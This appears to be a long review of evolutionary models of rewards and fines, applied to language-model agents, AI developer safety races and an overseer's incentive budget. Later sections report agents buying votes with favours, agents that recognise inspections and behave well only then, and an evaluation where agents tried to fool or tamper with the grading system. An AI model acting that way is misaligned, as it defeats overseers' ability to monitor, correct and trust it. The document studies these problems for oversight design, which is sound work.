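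θ ≥ [ln(ω/(1 − ω))/((N − 1)β) − δ]/a.

Nguyen and colleagues print this formula with only the first term divided by a, which makes the payment too small when a is below 1. For the reference case with β = 0.1, a = 0.8 and a target of 99%, the correct minimum payment is 1.86. Their version gives 1.60, which produces cooperation only 93% of the time.

Reaching a cooperation target can require a larger payment than the one that maximises welfare. With a reward efficiency of 1 and 100 people, the formulas give the highest welfare per episode when the payment produces cooperation about 97% of the time, whatever the selection intensity (β). At β = 0.1, that payment is 1.38, while a 99% target requires 1.48.

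### Rewards against fines

Nguyen and colleagues also compare rewards and fines that have the same effect on behaviour. If the two are equally efficient, rewards give at least as much welfare at every payment whenever

a ≥ (N − 2)/(N + 2(N − 1)H),

where H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1). For 100 people, this is only about 0.09. A reward with an efficiency above about 0.54 does at least as well as any fine, however efficient the fine.

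Cases where fines were worth using were hard to find. When cooperating had a benefit of b = 2 and a cost of c = 1, the best fine was zero at every selection intensity plotted. The example in which some fine was better than none had a benefit 25 times the cost (b = 5 and c = 0.2). In that game, rewards with an efficiency of 0.3 always beat fines with an efficiency of 0.45, but fines with an efficiency of 0.6 did better than those rewards at some payments.

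These results depend heavily on which periods the sum includes. Like most of the cost formulas, the sum covers only periods when cooperators and defectors are both present, and it assumes that half the episodes begin with a lone cooperator. With 100 people, the average share of cooperators during an episode therefore never exceeds about 54%, even with a very strong incentive. Putting this maximum into the rule a > 2x − 1 gives the threshold of 0.09.

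The sum also obscures most of the benefit of cooperation. In the reference case with β = 0.1 and no incentive, everyone cooperates only 0.004% of the time, yet welfare per episode is about 49,000, against a maximum of 52,000 under fully efficient rewards. Incentives can add only about 5% by this measure, so unsurprisingly fines seem to do more harm than good.

### Counting the time when everyone cooperates

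If random switches are rare, the population is uniform nearly all the time, and long-run welfare depends mainly on the two uniform states. Let p be the share of time that everyone cooperates. Average welfare per person is then approximately

with rewards: p[(b − c) − (1 − a)θ]

with fines: p(b − c) − (1 − p)(1 + a)θ.

The table applies these formulas to the reference case with β = 0.1. The first column lists aθ, the change in the target's payoff, so the institution spends more than the listed amount when the efficiency is 0.7.

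| Change in target's payoff | Time with everyone cooperating | Rewards, a = 1 | Fines, a = 1 | Rewards, a = 0.7 | Fines, a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.6% | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.00 | −1.20 |
| 1.02 | 50% | 0.50 | −0.52 | 0.28 | −0.74 |
| 1.25 | 91% | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.62 |
| 1.48 | 99% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| 2.00 | 99.99% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 1.00 |

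Small fines are the worst policy in the table because people keep defecting and being fined. Fines large enough to make cooperation the norm reduce total welfare very little, since they are rarely needed. Even a fully efficient reward is only slightly better than such fines, and at a target of 99% a reward must have an efficiency above 0.98 to beat an equally efficient fine. The efficiency threshold for the sum over episodes was 0.09.

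With an efficiency of 0.7, rewards give the highest welfare when everyone cooperates about 91% of the time. Raising cooperation to 99% lowers welfare from 0.42 to 0.36, because the extra waste in rewarding every cooperator is greater than the benefit of the extra cooperation.

Han, Duong and Perc (2024), in *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, make the same general point that more cooperation need not mean higher welfare. In the table, however, each increase in the fine from 0.50 upwards raises both cooperation and welfare.

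The approximation leaves out fines on the few defectors who keep appearing, but these fines make little difference. In the earlier calculation, with a random switch every 10,000 updates and a payment of 1.48, they cost the institution about 25,000 over an average wait and episode. If the defectors lose the same amount, the total loss is 50,000, while cooperation adds about 1.05 million. Rewards over the same period total 1.56 million, so wasting about 3% of that money would cause the same loss as the fines.

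### Standing budgets and frequent mistakes

Punishment may be expensive even when nobody is fined, if the institution has to maintain a police force. *The competitive advantage of institutional reward* (Dong, Sasaki and Zhang, 2019) models a public goods game in which each player pays a fixed fee beforehand. When everyone cooperates, a fully efficient reward institution returns the fee to the players, while a punishment institution keeps it despite having nobody to punish.

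The main example has groups of four, a contribution of 1 and r = 2, so each player earns 1 if everyone cooperates and pays no fee. With a fee of 0.3, the model's equations give about 58% cooperation and an average payoff of 0.57 under rewards alone. Fines can sustain full cooperation once it is established, but the fee reduces the payoff to 0.70. A mixture that spends 78% of the money on rewards can also sustain full cooperation, and the rewards return enough of the fee to raise the payoff to 0.93.

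The best mixture of rewards and fines uses the smallest share of fines that still makes defecting unprofitable. If the fee is at least 0.5, rewards alone can produce full cooperation, and fines only waste money. If the fee is below 0.125, neither rewards nor fines establish cooperation, so the institution should avoid fines.

Dong, Sasaki and Zhang then let players sometimes err by choosing at random. At an error rate of 0.01, fines or a mixture of fines and rewards still gave the highest payoff for some intermediate fees, but at a rate of 0.1 rewards were best at every fee. Frequent errors keep producing defectors, so the institution keeps imposing fines that no longer secure a high level of cooperation. Rewards remained best under large errors even when the institution sometimes rewarded defectors or punished cooperators by mistake.

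The case for fines in the previous table therefore requires a strong deterrent, rare defection, and an institution that costs little to maintain while nobody defects.

### Welfare among neighbours

On networks, the cheapest effective payment can also differ from the one that maximises welfare. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* simulates the same game as Han, Lynch and colleagues, on the same grid of 10,000 players. When the institution paid only cooperators with at least one defecting neighbour, the cheapest payment that achieved more than 90% cooperation was about 2.6, while the payment that maximised welfare was about 3.0.

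These rewards had an efficiency of 1, so spending more on them did not directly affect welfare. The difference probably arose because larger payments spread cooperation faster, which raises the total payoff over the 50 generations of each simulation. The advantage would matter less over a longer period if both payments eventually led to similar levels of cooperation.

The simulations also covered an institution that paid every cooperator in the population. When the efficiency of rewards was 1 or less, the cheapest payment that secured full cooperation was also the best for welfare. When it was above 1, welfare kept rising with spending. If the institution stopped paying before everyone cooperated, the cheapest payment and the best payment for welfare could differ even when rewards were inefficient.

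### Where the money comes from and where it goes

The welfare formulas count a fine as a pure loss, but a government can spend the money it collects. If it recovers the whole fine, the defector's loss is offset by somebody else's gain, and welfare falls only by the cost of imposing the fine. In the reference case with an efficiency of 1, this halves the loss from fines. Becker regarded fines as transfers for this reason, unlike prison sentences, which both harm the offender and cost the public money. The formulas are better suited to prison sentences and to penalties that damage or confiscate something nobody else can use.

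Rewards need funding. In *The role of administrative costs in policies to improve cooperation*, Vaccario, Verginer and Schweitzer (2026) study a government that taxes everyone's income at the same rate and pays a bonus to people it identifies as cooperators. Each person plays four others per round. Two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0.

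If everyone cooperates, each person earns 12 before the bonus, but a single defector would earn 20, so the bonus must be at least 8. With perfect identification, everyone receives 12 + 8 = 20, and a 40% tax covers the bonuses and leaves each person with 12, the same as before the bonus.

Identification errors make the bonus harder to finance. If the government classifies people correctly 90% of the time, a defector has a 10% chance of receiving the bonus, so the bonus must rise to 10 and the tax to about 43%. At 70% accuracy, the bonus must be 20 and the tax about 54%. The money still returns to the population, but some cooperators are misclassified and miss out.

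Unlike the bonuses, administration uses up resources. Vaccario and colleagues include the cost of repairing the damage defectors cause and the cost of identifying cooperators, which applies to the whole population and rises with accuracy. They find that perfect cooperation is impossible with these costs, but that the government can still achieve high levels if it adjusts its accuracy as cooperation changes. In the example above, spending 1 per person on identification would reduce average income from 12 to 11 in every round, even if nobody defected.

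## Language-model agents and AI developers under sanctions

Researchers have begun to run these games with language-model agents, which are programs that act on the replies of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The model receives the rules and history of the game as text and replies with a move. Other researchers apply the theory to AI developers, which may neglect safety to stay ahead of their rivals.

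### Agents that can choose sanctions

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted the experiment of Gürerk and colleagues for seven agents. In each of 15 rounds, an agent chose a group with or without sanctions and contributed up to 20 tokens to that group's pot, which grew by a factor of 1.6. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 more tokens on one another. As in the original experiment, each token spent either gave the recipient one token or took away three. The prompts explained the rules but gave the agents no goal.

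| Player | Average contribution | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (original experiment) | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
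| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Newer models have since superseded all of these. The o1 and o3 models are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, and they contributed less than the others. The o1-mini agents contributed five tokens or fewer in 69% of their decisions, and one agent's written reason was that this "allows me to maximize my own payoff". The o3-mini agents at low and medium effort mostly contributed about ten tokens each time, whatever happened.

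People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. At these prices, two agents who reward each other end up with as many tokens as they had before, so rewards encourage contributions only if they go mainly to high contributors. Punishments destroy tokens but deter low contributions more strongly than rewards do.

The main experiment does not show that sanctions caused the cooperation, because every agent could join a group with sanctions. GPT-4o agents contributed well with almost no punishment, whereas o3-mini agents at medium effort always chose sanctions and still contributed only about half their tokens. Most models played five games, but o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort played only one each.

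### Punishment that lowered contributions

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared games with and without punishment. The agents ran on six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of models, and played ten rounds in groups of four. A punishment point again cost one token and took away three. In the human experiments Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens. Among the agents, punishment lowered contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size.

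Without punishment, people's contributions had almost collapsed by the last round, while the agents still gave between 8.0 and 15.6 of their 20 tokens. An agent that already gives 15.6 tokens cannot add another twelve. This limit explains why the agents gained less than people, but not why their contributions fell.

Poorly aimed punishment may be part of the reason. At three of the six model sizes, agents who contributed more received more punishment, although the largest model punished low contributors instead. Agents did not seem to be retaliating, since those punished in one round were no more likely to punish in the next. Teo treats these patterns as tentative because they changed with model size and prompt wording. The software also recorded a punishment of zero whenever it could not read an agent's answer, so agents probably punished more than it recorded.

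The agents may not have understood the threat of punishment either. The prompts that Teo prints for the contribution decision do not mention punishment, so agents may have had to infer it from earlier rounds. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) found that a seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, one of the sizes Teo used, was poor at this kind of inference. In questions about a different game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%.

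### Managers who reward and punish

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, put one agent in a group of five in charge of enforcement. This manager could see everyone's contribution and, each round, spend up to ten tokens of its own earnings on rewards and up to ten on punishments. Each token spent raised or lowered another agent's payoff by three. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3, Grok 3 and Qwen Plus, and were instructed to maximise their own earnings.

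In groups where every agent ran on Grok, cooperation, defined as contributing any amount, rose from 16% without a manager to 100% with one. But only the groups with a manager could exchange messages. In a separate test without managers, messages alone raised Grok's cooperation from 4.5% to 95%. Qwen's cooperation was 62% with messages alone and between 56% and 76% with both messages and a manager. Most of the apparent effect of enforcement may therefore come from communication.

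Mixed groups provide a better comparison because their agents could exchange messages with or without a manager. Removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in groups that included a Qwen agent, but by only 0.5 points in the mix without one. Four Claude agents kept a single Qwen agent cooperating without a manager. Enforcement thus mattered most when a group contained more than one likely defector.

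Agents elected a manager as enforcer every five rounds, and some privately offered favours in exchange for votes. When the manager received no salary, only Claude and Qwen agents did this. With a salary of five tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok agents did it too, and Qwen agents did it about twice as often. Only GPT-4o agents never offered favours. Groups rarely voted a manager out. Those running on a single model never did so in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 4 of 48. Seyedin and colleagues ran most versions of the game only five times and do not report how much the results varied.

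### Contracts, mediators and reputation

Agents may not need a separate enforcer if they can make binding agreements. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared several mechanisms for making cooperation profitable in four social dilemmas. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, each told to maximise its own points. Without any of the mechanisms, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. The newer models defected even without reasoning, so reasoning alone does not explain selfish play.

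Under a contract, agents agree in advance who will pay whom after each possible outcome. In one of the games, two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 3 while the cooperator earns nothing. If the contract makes a lone defector pay the cooperator 1.5, the defector keeps only 1.5, less than the 2 it would earn by cooperating. The payment works like a fine that goes to the victim. Neither agent pays anything while both cooperate, and no outside body has to fund the payments, though someone must be able to enforce them.

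Mediation lets agents delegate their choice to a third party. A mediator might cooperate if everyone has delegated the decision and defect otherwise. Tewolde and colleagues had the agents propose contracts or mediators and vote on the proposals. They also tested repeated play with the same partners, and a reputation system in which partners changed every round but agents could see each other's past behaviour.

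In the next table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models with higher payoffs became more common.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' past partners | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partners' own records only | 0.32 | – |
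| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all of these arrangements can support full cooperation, but universal defection is also stable under each. The differences in the middle column show how well particular models found the cooperative solution. Agents cooperated less when they also saw how their partners' earlier partners had behaved.

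### Response and replacement

A fine can reduce defection among agents in two ways. A fined agent may start to cooperate during the game, or it may keep defecting and earn less until whoever chose it switches to another model. The experiments with punishment and managers measure the first effect, while the evolutionary models in earlier sections describe the second, which works even if no agent changes its behaviour. Teo's finding that agents responded badly to punishment is therefore not evidence against those models.

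In the simulation by Tewolde and colleagues, models under contracts achieved 80% of the possible gain from cooperation when all were equally common, and nearly all of it after selection. Without any arrangement, selection made outcomes worse because it removed the few agents that still cooperated. Selection can also change how the models rank. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff at first but the second-lowest at the end, when fewer of the agents it did well against remained.

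This simulation assumes that people choose models only by their payoffs in the game. If people also consider a model's price or programming skill, fines influence their choice only when the fines are large enough to outweigh differences in price or skill. The simulation also has a fixed set of six models, so no new defectors appear.

Agents' response to incentives can also interfere with their replacement through selection. An agent that cooperates only when a manager is watching earns as much under that manager as one that always cooperates, so selection does not remove it. If enforcement later lapses, many agents may be ready to defect. They would resemble the opportunists in García and Traulsen's model, who contribute only when an institution exists to punish them.

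### Rewards and fines in a race between developers

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models two companies racing to dominate a field of AI. A company that follows safety precautions pays a cost in each round and advances at a speed of 1. A company that ignores them pays nothing and advances at a higher speed s, but a disaster may wipe out everything it has gained. The winner takes a large prize, which the companies share if they finish together.

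Suppose s is 1.5, the risk of disaster is 60%, and the prize is so large that other costs and benefits hardly matter. The formulas then give the following average payoffs per round, where 1 is the prize divided by the number of rounds that a safe company needs to finish:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 0.50 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Two safe companies do better than two unsafe ones. But against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, unsafe companies earn 0.45 on average and safe ones 0.25, so unsafe development tends to spread. This conflict arises when the risk of disaster is between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), which is 33% to 78% in the example. At higher risks, safe development spreads without incentives. At lower risks, two unsafe companies do better than two safe ones because the extra speed is worth the risk.

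In this model, the safe companies themselves provide the incentives, which change speeds instead of payoffs. A safe company can slow an unsafe rival, for instance by reporting misconduct or refusing to collaborate, or speed up another safe company by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also slows the company that takes it.

Punishment can work even if it halts both the unsafe company and its punisher, so that neither wins the prize. Against an even mix of rivals, punishers then earn 0.25 on average and unsafe companies 0.15. Han and colleagues show that such punishment favours safe development throughout the range where safe development needs support. As with peer punishment in other games, punishers lose nothing when they meet only safe companies.

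Punishment can do harm when the risk of disaster is low. At a risk of 20%, two unsafe companies earn 0.60 each, compared with 0.50 for two safe ones. If a safe company can stop an unsafe rival while slowing itself only to a speed of 0.9, punishers earn more than unsafe companies and replace them, which leaves everyone with 0.50. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. But the calculation includes only the companies' losses. If disasters also hurt the public, safe development could be better for society even at this risk.

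Rewards avoid over-regulation because they do not slow safe development overall if each company gains at least as much speed from its partner as it gives up. But they may have to be very effective. With the example's payoffs and a 60% risk, evolution favours two companies that reward each other over unsafe ones only if they reach a speed above 1.8. At a 75% risk, 1.125 is enough. Rewards also create a second-order problem, because a safe company that accepts help without giving any moves ahead of the company that helped it.

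Much of this depends on the assumption of a single large prize. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) points out that several AI systems may instead coexist and specialise. It also criticises existing models for leaving out users, whose trust in AI products could influence how much developers invest in safety.

### The race with people and language models

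In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a similar race online. Safe development moved a player forward one step per round, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The leader won 100 units but could lose everything in a setback. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which the leader had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

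These three maximums fall below, inside and above the range in which the earlier model predicts a conflict. Pham and colleagues reconstructed an evolutionary model for this experiment, which predicts unsafe choices 98% of the time at a maximum of 60%, but only 2% of the time at 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference between people's choices at these two levels. Their version of the model fitted the data best when payoffs had very little influence on which behaviour spread.

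The rules of the race may also explain why a higher maximum had so little effect. A single unsafe round is enough to win a nine-round race against a rival who is always safe, and it adds only a 10% risk of a setback even when the maximum is 90%. The expected payoff is then about 99, compared with 59 for two players who are always safe and share the prize. A penalty that grows in proportion to the number of violations is therefore a weak deterrent when one violation can win the whole prize.

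People were more likely to act unsafely if their rival had just done so or if they had fallen behind. Their general willingness to take risks, measured before the race, did not predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for the effects of rivals and race position only after the data had failed to support their original hypotheses. They recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, but the experiment did not test whether less competition makes people act more safely, because every pair competed under the same rules.

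Pham and colleagues ran the race with language models, including some newer than those in the experiments with sanctions. In the first five rounds, people were unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%. The models varied less from game to game than people did from one another.

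Changing the prompt could affect choices as much as changing the risk. When Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. No institution could fine or reward the players in either version of the race, so the results show only how players responded to a risk built into the game.

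### When a minimum standard lowers safety

Regulators can also require a minimum level of safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a developer that builds a general AI model and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. Both can invest in safety, and they share the revenue from the final product. A minimum that applies only to the specialist can make the product less safe, even though penalties are strict enough that both companies always comply.

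Suppose, for example, that two companies equally split revenue of 4 for each unit of safety in the final product, and each pays the square of the amount of safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit, so the product has a safety level of 2 and each company earns 3.

Suppose the specialist must deliver a safety level of at least 1.6. The developer can add nothing, because the specialist will have to make up the difference, and the product then has a safety level of only 1.6. The developer's profit rises from 3 to 3.2, while the specialist's falls to 0.64. A minimum below 1.5 has no effect, because the developer still earns more by investing. A minimum above 2 raises safety, because the specialist would give up the project if it had to pay the entire cost, so the developer has to contribute.

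The example fixes the division of revenue, whereas Laufer and colleagues mostly let the companies bargain over it once they know the rules. They find that weak standards for specialists alone can backfire in a wide range of cases, and that standards for both companies can make both better off. In the example, the regulator could require the developer to reach a safety level of 1.2 and the specialist to raise it to 2.4. Each would then add 1.2 units and earn 3.36, more than without regulation. Without regulation, both invest too little because each receives only half the revenue from its own investment in safety, much like the players in a public goods game.

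## What an overseer of AI agents would have to spend

An overseer could reward or fine AI agents instead of setting standards for the developers who deploy them. It can use the models of institutional incentives to estimate the cost if successful agents become more common, as they do when operators (the companies and people who run agents) copy those with good results and drop the rest.

### Payoffs, selection and mutation among AI agents

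The terms of the models translate as follows:

| In the models | Among AI agents |
|---|---|
| Payoff | Whatever makes operators more likely to keep or copy an agent, such as revenue or completed tasks |
| Copying a more successful player | An operator replaces an agent with one that has done better elsewhere |
| Selection intensity (β) | How strictly operators choose on performance |
| Mutation | A new version, or further training (fine-tuning), that changes an agent's behaviour |

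Several researchers already treat AI systems as evolving populations. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a generation as one cycle of training and deployment, lasting about three months to a year. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) treats agents inside firms as replicating units selected for predictive accuracy and profit. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) uses a parameter β, as in the Fermi rule, to set how strongly a model's success affects its chance of having successors.

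Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated what happens without an overseer. Each of 512 simulated users had an assistant based on one of three language models and instructed to favour either its own interests or the group's. The assistants played three social dilemmas, and users copied more successful setups according to the Fermi rule. In groups of 64, only 9% to 19% of users ended up with group-minded assistants, depending on the game. Total payoffs in these groups were 4% to 23% of the way from the worst possible to the best, compared with 57% to 91% in groups of four. Willis and colleagues conclude that large deployments need institutions to support cooperation.

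### The budget for 100 agents

The budget figures below come from applying published formulas to AI agents, not from a published study. They use the reference case of 100 agents, with b = 2, c = 1 and β = 1. In each round, the overseer pays or fines each target once, and each operator gets, on average, one chance to replace its agent.

Under Duong and Han's formula, the overseer must pay about 1.07 per agent to keep everyone cooperating 99% of the time. Rewarding 100 compliant agents costs about 107 every round. Cooperation adds b − c = 1 per agent, or 100 in total, so the rewards cost more than the cooperation is worth. If b were 5, the rewards would cost about 110 and cooperation would add 400.

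Fines cost far less. Suppose a new defector appears every 100 rounds, and imposing a fine costs the overseer as much as the agent loses. A fine of 1.07 barely exceeds the gain from defecting, so defectors linger and sometimes spread, and the overseer spends an average of about 1.7 per round. With a fine of 5, an operator who compares a defector with a cooperator switches to cooperation 98% of the time. The overseer then imposes about one fine per new defector and spends an average of 0.05 per round.

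Monitoring therefore accounts for nearly all the ongoing cost of punishment. If inspecting an agent costs 0.1, inspecting all 100 costs 10 per round, almost 200 times as much as the fines. Rewards require the same inspections, because the overseer has to know who complied. Fines are worthwhile in this example only if inspections cost less than about 1 per agent per round.

The overseer cannot stop spending once everyone cooperates. Lo and Zhao calculate how quickly helpful AI systems decline relative to purely self-interested ones after human control ends, if people support all systems equally. When helping people reduces a system's growth by 5%, the ratio of helpful to self-interested systems falls to about 8% of its earlier level in 50 cycles.

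### Funding the rewards with a levy

The agents' operators could fund the rewards themselves by each paying a levy of 1.07 per round, which would give the overseer the 107 it needs. Charging everyone equally doesn't change the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors, as in the model of Chen and colleagues. When all agents cooperate, each operator gets the levy back as a reward and keeps the gain of 1. A lone defector pays the levy but receives no reward, so it earns about 0.93, while each cooperator earns 0.98.

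If agents can evade the levy, the second-order free-rider problem returns. An agent that cooperates and collects the reward but avoids the levy earns 1.07 more than the others. The fixation formula gives one such agent about a 66% chance of spreading its strategy to the whole population, which would leave the fund empty.

If evaders of the levy lose the reward, cooperators gain nothing by evading. But defectors have no reward to lose, so those who evade regain their full advantage of 1.02. The overseer therefore needs to collect the levy before agents can take part, for example through a platform that deducts it from every transaction. Like the entry charge in the model of Sasaki and colleagues, this requires the power to exclude those who don't pay.

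Lo and Zhao find a similar dilemma among the humans who monitor AI. In their model, some people pay to check which systems behave well and support those, while others support systems without checking. If everyone benefits equally from well-behaved AI, checking dies out. If the people who check keep part of the benefit for themselves, checking can survive, but only if enough people do it.

### Bonuses and supervisors for a team of agents

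*Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) studies an overseer who can choose both the number of agents and their pay. The agents work on a joint task and, other things equal, prefer to put in less effort. The overseer sees only a noisy measure of their total output and pays each agent a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to that measure. The agents dislike variable income, so noise makes bonuses expensive.

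With a fixed team size, the overseer should offer smaller bonuses when the measure is noisier. This changes if the overseer also chooses the team size n and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to n^γ, with γ above 1. The best bonus per unit of output is then

q(γ − 1)/γ,

where q is the price of a unit of output. The formula does not include the level of noise, the cost of effort or the agents' dislike of risk. If γ is 2, the bonus is always half the price. When the variance of the noise doubles for every team size, the overseer keeps the bonus the same and cuts the team by about 29%.

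Every agent receives this bonus on the whole team's output, so ten agents would together collect five times the output's value. By Ray's formulas, the fixed payment is therefore negative, so each agent pays a fee and earns it back through bonuses. Like the levy, the fee does not depend on what the agent does, so it does not change the incentive.

The overseer can also hire a supervisory AI agent, which spends resources to make the measure more accurate and needs its own bonus. When γ is 2, the supervisor is worth its cost only if it lets the overseer more than double the team. Ray finds that a supervisor is least useful when measurement is already very accurate, or so noisy that motivating the supervisor costs too much.

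Ray recommends smaller teams when monitoring is difficult, but Duong and Han's formula requires larger payments in smaller populations. The results differ because each extra agent in Ray's model makes performance harder to measure, while Duong and Han assume perfect measurement. Ray's agents also calculate how much effort to make, so no operator has to replace them. Ray's paper does not test its results on real agents.

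### Copies of a few models

The budget assumes that 100 agents behave independently, but many may be copies of the same AI model. Han and colleagues point out that existing models usually treat agents as independent even though agents with the same owner may coordinate. If operators replace all copies of an AI model together, the population has fewer independent units, and chance has more influence on which behaviour survives.

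The next table shows the payment needed for 99% cooperation at β = 1. The payment is higher if copies deal only with other models, because a cooperating model then gets no benefit from its own copies.

| Independent units among 100 agents | Payment if copies never meet | Payment if everyone meets everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 1.35 | 1.26 |
| 5 | 2.65 | 2.17 |
| 3 | 4.30 | 3.32 |

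With five units, rewards for 100 agents cost 217 to 265 per round, more than twice the value of their cooperation. Fines still cost nothing while everyone cooperates, but one harmful update can now make 20 agents defect at once.

Studies of language models as judges suggest that a large panel can contain few independent opinions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models provided only as much information as 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judges were worth about 2.6. That paper estimates the effective number from the average correlation ρ between the judges' errors:

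effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The average correlation was 0.36, with 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, so using several suppliers helped only a little. One hundred agents would count as five if ρ were about 0.19. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of more than 350 models, also found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. But operators will not necessarily replace models together because they make similar mistakes, so these figures do not directly give the number of units in the budget.

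Some defectors may also persist among copies that share the same fate. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) consider copies of an agent that can either complete a task or follow a rule of conduct. In 80% of generations, only copies that complete the task reproduce, and in the other 20%, only those that follow the rule do. An individual copy has the best chance of reproducing if it always completes the task, but a family whose members all do so dies out in the first generation that requires following the rule. In the family that grows fastest over the long run, 80% of copies complete the task and 20% follow the rule.

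An overseer who enforces a rule on all copies of an agent at once, but only occasionally, could encourage a mix of compliance and violation. In the model, violations disappear only when breaking the rule is never advantageous.

### Agents that recognise inspections

Inspectors may also misjudge agents, which raises the necessary payment just as wrongful fines raise the necessary fine. If they judge 90% of agents correctly, the payment rises from 1.07 to 1.33. The overseer then pays 90 of the 100 cooperators, at a cost of 120 per round.

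Agents that recognise inspections and behave well only during them cause a larger problem. An agent that recognises half of all inspections faces half the average penalty, so the fine has to double to deter it as strongly. If it recognises them all, no fine deters it. Brennan and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation from the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 agents worked on cybersecurity tasks. An independent investigation found that much of their activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the grading system.

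Higher fines can make such evasion more attractive. In Lo and Zhao's model, a penalty π takes away that share of an agent's growth. Complying costs 10% of growth, and appearing to comply costs 15% but fools every inspection. Inspectors judge all other agents wrongly 10% of the time, so honest agents sometimes pay the penalty too. The resulting growth, relative to an agent with no costs or penalties, is as follows:

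| Penalty | Openly self-interested | Compliant | Appears compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. The upper limit exists because the overseer wrongly penalizes some compliant agents but does not penalize agents that fool the inspectors. More accurate inspections raise this limit, so the overseer may gain more from improving them than from increasing fines.

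### When operators select for something else

An agent's price, speed and skill may matter more to operators than the overseer's payments. If defectors are also cheaper to run by 0.5 per round, the necessary payment rises from 1.07 to 1.57. If qualities unrelated to cooperation make operators' choice of agent more random, β falls. At β = 0.01, the necessary payment is 5.66, and rewards for 100 agents cost 566 per round.

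The simulations by Willis and colleagues leave out brand loyalty and the cost of switching between models. They also scale payoffs from 0 to 1, so with β = 1 even the largest payoff difference gives a user only a 73% chance of copying a more successful setup. The overseer would need data on how operators choose agents before it could set a payment.

Testing can favour the wrong agents before the overseer's incentives apply. In the model of Brennan and colleagues, a test environment that rewards only completed tasks selects for agents that complete the task every time, even when doing so breaks a rule. An overseer who rewards good conduct only after deployment would have to counteract that earlier selection.

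### Frequent new versions

The payment of 1.07 assumes that mutation is rare, but developers may release new versions too often for that. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance per round of being replaced by a version that is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Under the same copying rule, a standard approximation gives these long-run averages for 100 agents, with inspection costs excluded:

| Reward or fine | Agents defecting | Cost of rewards per round | Cost of fines per round |
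|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 21% | 85 | 22 |
| 2.12 | 1% | 210 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 497 | 2.6 |

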